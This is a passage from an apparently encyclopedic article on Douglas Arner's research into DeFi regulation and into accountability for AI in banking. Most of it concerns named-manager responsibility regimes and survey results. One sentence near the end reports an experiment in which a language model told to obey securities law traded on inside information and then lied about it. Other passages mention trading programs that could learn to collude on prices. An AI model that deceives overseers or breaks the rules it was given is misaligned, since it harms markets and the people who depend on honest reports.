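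Supporters of DeFi can answer that these bankruptcies support their case, because the companies that failed were the kind of intermediary DeFi is meant to remove. The DeFi programs largely kept running, and a user who holds her own assets does not need to trust an exchange with them. Leal Buenfil and Hernández Romanowski (2022), in *Implications of Decentralized Finance for Competition, Antitrust Policy and Economic Growth*, think DeFi could also increase competition and make it easier for small businesses to raise capital, though they see problems for law enforcement. *DeFi Vs TradFi* (2025) points out that removing intermediaries also means that no one protects customers or enforces the rules by default.

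For *Building Castles in the Sky* (2025), Charamba, Shum and Arner asked ten people who work on decentralized finance (DeFi) whether it could do without central control. All ten saw centralized elements in the present system, and nine thought these were probably unavoidable. Even an automatic program needs people to write it, agree on its rules and fix its mistakes. The article calls this the decentralization paradox.

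The interviews are weak evidence because the researchers found seven of the ten interviewees through their own contacts, and only one was a computer engineer, although the article presents the group as people building DeFi. The article also notes that investors went to court after crypto firms collapsed, but firms like Celsius were centralized, so these cases are little help in judging whether real DeFi needs courts.

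Better support comes from outside the group. *Natural Centralization in Decentralized Finance*, a study of the Ethereum blockchain, found that intermediaries with private information about trades gain power even though anyone can enter the market. A 1% rise in the value of that information increased an intermediary's share of the profit by 0.57%. Ledger Insights reports that other researchers, themselves fans of DeFi, found severe centralization in most of it.

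Charamba and colleagues accept that a few systems come close to true DeFi. One is Uniswap, where people exchange cryptocurrencies through a program that never takes possession of their assets. Even there, two voters controlled 65% of the votes cast on how to run it. They suggest that exemptions for truly decentralized systems will seldom matter because such systems are so rare, but exempting Uniswap alone would exempt almost a quarter of trading on decentralized exchanges.

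The hardest case is Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its developers gave up their power to change it, so nobody could shut it down. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that users had laundered more than $7 billion through it. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because the software was not property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. The developers could still be prosecuted, and a Dutch court sentenced one of them to more than five years in prison.

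Charamba, Shum and Arner propose a compromise in which DeFi communities write many of their own rules but rely on the state for services such as investigating fraud and enforcing judgments. International arbitration already works this way, with national courts enforcing the decisions of private tribunals that businesses choose. The compromise would suit a lending platform that wants ordinary customers. It offers little to people who use DeFi because they do not trust their government, though the interviewees had named these people among those with the most to gain from DeFi.

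Arner's advice on international rules has changed as the industry has grown. In *150 years of Fintech*, Arner, Barberis and Buckley (2016) thought it was too early to harmonise fintech regulation between countries and wanted more experiments first. By 2024 Arner, Zetzsche, Buckley and Jamieson Kirkwood were writing about how to design an international consensus on crypto. In *Regulating DeFi Platforms*, Fletcher and Martinez (2026) also think that effective rules will require close coordination between countries, which existing international bodies can help to provide.

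### The 2023 book, teaching and outside roles

Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche brought their work together in *FinTech: Finance, Technology and Regulation*, which Cambridge University Press published online in November 2023. The book covers new technologies and ways to regulate them, and includes a chapter on AI. It is the most convenient introduction to the group's ideas, which are spread over dozens of overlapping articles. Readers who want a sceptical view of sandboxes or regtech will also need other sources, since the three have spent years advising governments on both.

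Arner has probably reached more people through teaching. He led the development of *Introduction to FinTech*, a free-to-join online course that the University of Hong Kong launched with the platform edX in May 2018. The university says the course has had over 100,000 learners from almost every country, though enrolment figures for online courses usually include many people who never finish.

In 2020 Hong Kong's Research Grants Council gave Arner one of its first Senior Research Fellowships. The fellowship supports his five-year project on how fintech and regtech can bring more people into the financial system and support the UN's development goals. He is also associate director of the HKU-Standard Chartered Foundation FinTech Academy.

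The Asia Global Institute lists Arner on the advisory boards of fintech organisations including the International RegTech Association, the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, SuperCharger Ventures and the Centre for Finance, Technology and Entrepreneurship. These roles keep him in touch with the industry, but some of the organisations stand to benefit if regulators adopt the technology he recommends.

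His biographies also describe him as a non-executive director of Aptorum Group, a biotechnology company listed on Nasdaq and Euronext, but give no dates for the post. The Asia Global Institute's biography places him among the fifteen most downloaded law authors on SSRN.

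## AI in finance and the posts in London and Cambridge, 2020 to 2026

In 2019 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that two thirds of the financial firms they surveyed used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. In Hong Kong, 89% of banks had adopted AI or planned to. Arner's work on fintech had dealt with companies that regulators noticed too late. With AI, regulators might also fail to understand a system they were watching closely.

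Arner first addressed the regulation of AI in finance in a working paper of February 2020 with Zetzsche, Buckley and Brian Tang, who founded a law and technology lab at HKU. The final version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the Sydney Law Review, and Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche reissued the argument as a chapter of their 2023 book. In the paper, "human in the loop" mainly means that identifiable people answer for what the system does, whereas engineers often use the phrase for a person who approves each decision a machine makes.

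### The risks and the black box problem

The black box problem is the risk that an AI system causes harm nobody foresaw or noticed, because people cannot understand how it works or do not supervise it. A bank could then argue in court that nobody was at fault, a defence that Buckley and colleagues want to remove.

The paper begins with data, because a system that learns from poor data gives poor answers. A lender that scores people on how regularly they use their phones might give lower scores to members of a religion who put their phones away one day a week. Systems can also affect each other. Trading programs that react within milliseconds have already caused flash crashes, and self-learning programs might learn that keeping prices high together is more profitable than competing. The paper calls such collusion likely in financial markets.

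Many banks depend on the same few technology companies, some of them unregulated, so a single breakdown or cyberattack could hit all these banks at once and threaten financial stability. An attacker could also feed false signals to trading systems to start a panic. The ethical worry is that a program with detailed data on a customer could steer her towards a product that benefits only the seller.

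The paper illustrates the legal risk with two banks. In 2020 the Australian bank Westpac had to pay a penalty of A$1.3 billion for 23 million breaches of financial crime law, partly caused by programming mistakes. Deutsche Bank ran anti-crime software for years with two settings wrongly defined. Both cases seem to involve ordinary software whose faults a programmer could have found by reading the code. They show that banks manage technology badly, but they are weak evidence for a problem specific to AI.

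### Why outside supervision falls short

A regulator could license each AI system before a bank uses it, much as governments approve medicines. Buckley and colleagues object that this would be slow and expensive, and that developers may change a program almost daily. A system that keeps learning will also soon differ from the version the regulator approved. A bank could reduce this last problem by freezing the model between updates and submitting each new version, but the objection about cost would remain.

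Outsourcing rules require banks to monitor their suppliers, but they do not cover systems that banks build themselves. One proposal would give such a system a limited legal personality and its own capital, and switch it off once legal claims had used up that capital. The paper rejects this because nobody can work out the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are unclear. It is cheaper for a supervisor to require reports and ban dangerous uses.

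The authors also doubt that AI can take over the compliance officer's job, because financial law relies on words like "fair" and "reasonable", whose meaning depends on the situation. Existing tests for senior staff are another problem, because they usually require experience in finance, which an AI expert from a software company may lack.

Punishment is the hardest part for supervisors. They normally have to prove negligence or bad intent, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Fines and bans also do not deter a program. The paper concludes that supervisors should put most of their effort into making banks govern their own AI.

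### Three tools and a named manager

The first tool is AI due diligence. Before a bank buys or deploys a system, it must review how the system works, what data it uses, and any gaps or biases in that data.

Explainability applies for as long as the system is in use. Somebody at the bank must be able to explain what the system does, where it fails and what risks it creates. How detailed the explanation needs to be depends on the possible harm and on whether a director, a supervisor, a court or a customer is asking.

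The paper also recommends independent review committees with experts from several fields. Axon, which makes body cameras for police, held back facial recognition on its committee's advice, while Google disbanded a review board after disagreements. The paper says regulators should create these committees but describes them as advisers to a firm's management, so it is unclear who would choose the members.

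Personal responsibility regimes make named senior managers of a financial firm answerable for defined areas of its business, and are meant to make banks take these tools seriously. Britain introduced one for banks in 2016, and Hong Kong introduced one for securities firms the same year. Australia followed in 2018 and required each bank to give the regulator a map of who was accountable for what. Buckley and colleagues propose adding AI explicitly to these duties. In June 2020 the international body for securities regulators had similarly suggested that firms designate senior managers to oversee AI.

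A later British case shows that such a regime can apply to technology. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system in 2018. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that a supplier was ready. The software was not AI, but the paper proposes extending the same duty to AI. The fine was small compared with the "dire personal consequences" that the authors expect to motivate managers.

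### A credit model that refuses the wrong people

Suppose a bank buys a credit model that uses phone records, and 2,000 of the bank's applicants switch off their phones every Saturday for religious reasons. The model scores them as unreliable, and the bank refuses 600 who would have repaid as dependably as the customers it accepts.

The bank has to answer to the applicants under discrimination law and to its supervisor for poor controls, even if another company built the model. It may be able to recover money from that company under their contract.

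The manager named as responsible for consumer lending answers for choosing the model and for letting the refusals continue. The supervisor would ask whether she knew that the model used phone records, whether anyone had compared refusal rates between groups and whether she could switch the model off. If a different manager is responsible for technology, he answers for the data feed. The board answers for its oversight of both. A review committee's approval would not excuse any of them, and if the committee had warned them in writing, their position would be much worse.

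Explainability is of limited help here. According to a 2021 post on Oxford Law Blogs, explanations are useful for checking whether a past loan decision relied on discriminatory data, but reveal little about how the whole model will behave in future. In this example, each explanation would list irregular phone use, which sounds harmless. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of refusals, and the bank may not record its customers' religion. The due diligence would have to include a test designed to find this kind of harm.

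The paper also leaves the manager's standard of responsibility unclear. It holds that she remains responsible for any harm, but also that proof of due diligence will be key to her defence. Existing regimes mostly require reasonable steps, so a manager who tested the model carefully could escape punishment even though 600 people had lost loans. That seems fair to her, but it leaves a narrower form of the black box defence available.

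Punishing a manager does not compensate the borrowers, who need other laws for that. European data protection law gives people a limited right to avoid fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, which puts pressure on lenders to explain their decisions, as IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* points out.

### Objections

People tend to defer to a computer that is usually right. A loan officer who has agreed with a model 500 times will probably agree again, especially when its output comes with a plausible reason. Buckley and colleagues partly recognise this, warning that staff may lose the skills they need to challenge AI. They also report that senior people at some large Australian banks accepted assurances from AI developers that they would have rejected from any other supplier.

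They recommend a change of attitude, helped by a list of questions from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Buyers should ask, for example, whether something simpler would work as well and whether the system can detect when its output is uncertain. These are good questions, but a manager's fear of punishment does not make her staff better at noticing errors. A bank could learn more by slipping known mistakes into the cases its staff review and counting how many they catch.

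The paper itself raises several other objections. Managers may not want to restrict a profitable system, just as they did not want to stop selling complex securities before 2008. Strict liability could also drive careful people out of these jobs. The paper suggests combining individual duties with some collective ones, and letting a start-up's directors pool their expertise at first, so that no single director needs experience in both finance and AI.

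The proposal is weakest on harm that arises from interactions between firms. If the pricing systems of two banks learn to avoid competing, each manager can truthfully say that nobody at her bank arranged it. For such cases, the paper offers only the same three tools and the threat of severe penalties. After the 2008 crisis, Arner criticised regulators for watching individual firms and neglecting the links between them. A regime in which each manager answers for one firm also neglects those links.

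Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, concentrates on these links. He argues in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that authorities should stop demanding explainable models, which he considers a concern left over from before AI. He writes that banks cannot explain how their systems decide, and that competition will force them to use the systems anyway. The piece is a reprint of a VoxEU column, *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges*.

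Danielsson also thinks AI will speed up crises. Banks buy similar systems from the same vendors, so the systems may all sell at once, and a panic that used to take days could be over in minutes. He wants authorities to build their own AI, connect it directly to the banks' systems to test how they would respond, and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically. A version of the column from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) adds an experiment in which a language model told to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it.

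Danielsson and Arner agree that penalties do not work on software. Arner and his co-authors would penalise the people in charge of it, but Danielsson notes that individual bankers are already very hard to hold accountable. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, differs from Danielsson on explanations, though it was not replying to him. In *Managing explanations*, the BIS treats explainability as essential but admits that current techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper suggests setting explanation requirements according to risk and weighing explainability against the better performance of complex models, with safeguards such as frequent testing, circuit breakers and human oversight.

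The BIS position is more convincing for loans, because a lender has time to investigate a refusal and can use a simpler model if it cannot explain a complex one. Danielsson is more persuasive about a market panic, when no review committee could meet in time. Even then, a named manager can be held accountable for decisions made beforehand, such as how much the system may sell in an hour.

### From one remedy to five

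By May 2025 Arner was sorting the risks of AI into five groups in his talks. In July 2026 his *AI in Finance* added responses to each group.

| Risk group | Arner's response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Macro | Scenario analysis |
| Sectoral | Financial regulation, human in the loop, external validation and monitoring, sandboxes and testing |
| Infrastructure | Resilience, competitiveness and security, including the AI supply chain |
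| Malicious actors | Regtech, suptech (technology that authorities use in their own supervision) and cooperation |
| Culture | Education |

The human in the loop was the centre of the framework in 2021, but it is now one measure for one group of risks. The new arrangement also includes external monitoring, described in the earlier paper as unlikely to work well by itself. The slides are too brief to show whether Arner has changed his mind about what supervisors can achieve. But the new arrangement better answers the objection about harm between firms, because it treats shared suppliers and economy-wide effects as separate problems that a bank manager cannot solve.

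The 2026 slides also list the choices a government faces. It can write new rules for AI or apply old ones, make them binding or voluntary, and cover all industries with one law or leave each to its own regulator. Arner links these choices to his paper with Christine Meng Lu Wang, "Governing Artificial Intelligence in Finance", whose subtitle refers to balancing sustainable development, innovation, risk and competitiveness. In his 2007 book, Arner had likewise urged governments to pursue development and stability together. Competitiveness fits less easily with those goals, since a country that wants to attract AI firms has a reason to regulate them lightly.

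### London, Cambridge and Hong Kong

In his June 2021 slides, *AI in Finance*, Arner (2021) listed only his Hong Kong positions. By May 2025 he was also using the title Sir Roy Goode Chair at Queen Mary University of London's Centre for Commercial Law Studies, where he had held a fellowship before moving to Hong Kong. He probably took up the chair between those dates.

Arner is affiliated with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the university's business school. The affiliation had begun by April 2026, when the centre listed him on a research team without giving a job title. In July 2026 he listed Cambridge first among his affiliations and used a Cambridge email address.

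Arner appears to have kept his Hong Kong chair throughout. The 2025 slides list both the Kerry Holdings professorship and the London chair. HKU's biography still lists the professorship, and the 2026 slides still list HKU.

### The Cambridge survey

Arner was one of more than forty named researchers on the team's report, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 628 organisations operating in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintech firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors, and 130 regulators and central banks.

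Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. Only 14% of firms said AI had transformed their strategy. Just over half were trying or using agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. The survey was voluntary and self-reported, and small firms were over-represented, so these figures probably overstate adoption across the industry.

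The survey also asked who should bear the main responsibility when AI causes harm.

| Preferred answer | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated financial firm | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Shared or joint responsibility | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| The vendor directly | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Depends on the case | 35% | 39% | 29% |

Regulators are closest to the 2021 proposal, but well under half of them agree with it. The firms' answers are a good argument for writing the rule down, because a bank that expects to share the blame with its vendor has less reason to check what it buys.

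Checking has also become harder. According to a report by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms use systems built on another company's general-purpose model, which the responsible manager usually cannot inspect. Vendors rated 52% of their clients as having little or no expertise in explainability tools. Half of the firms said they used explainability methods. The report's conclusion gives the figure as under a quarter, apparently confusing it with the 23% who were unsure or said the question did not apply. About two thirds did not monitor their models for bias, so most firms would miss the 600 wrongly refused borrowers.

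Supervisors are poorly placed to make up for this. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on firms' use of AI, and 5% collected data on discrimination. These figures support the 2021 paper's doubts about outside supervision, but they are also a problem for its own solution, because managers will not fear a regulator who never asks about their models.

The report also says that AI agents are making manual oversight "increasingly ineffective", above all in software engineering, where AI writes more code than people can review. This is the researchers' judgement, since the survey did not measure how well people catch errors, though 51% of respondents did count the loss of human oversight among the main risks. The report urges regulators to use AI agents themselves.

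If the researchers are right, requiring a person to approve every output will achieve little. Arner's version of the human in the loop would work better, since a manager can still decide what a system may do, limit the damage and turn it off. But a manager can only fairly be held responsible for a system she had a real chance to understand. Taken seriously, the proposal would therefore stop many banks from using some of their most capable models for decisions such as lending. Buckley and colleagues did not estimate what that would cost.

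### AI risk beyond finance

In his papers and talks on AI in finance, Arner says little about AI's dangers outside finance. Buckley and colleagues mention mass unemployment and the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human abilities, and write that discussion of the singularity is no longer science fiction. They think their framework could work in any regulated industry but accept that it may not address AI's wider effects on society. In 2026, in slides on culture and education, Arner cited a news report that nearly a quarter of Hong Kong students could not finish their homework without AI.

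None of these works estimates the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, or proposes a policy for preventing it. In the Cambridge survey, 44% of all respondents expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030, but only 9% put such AI among their main risks.
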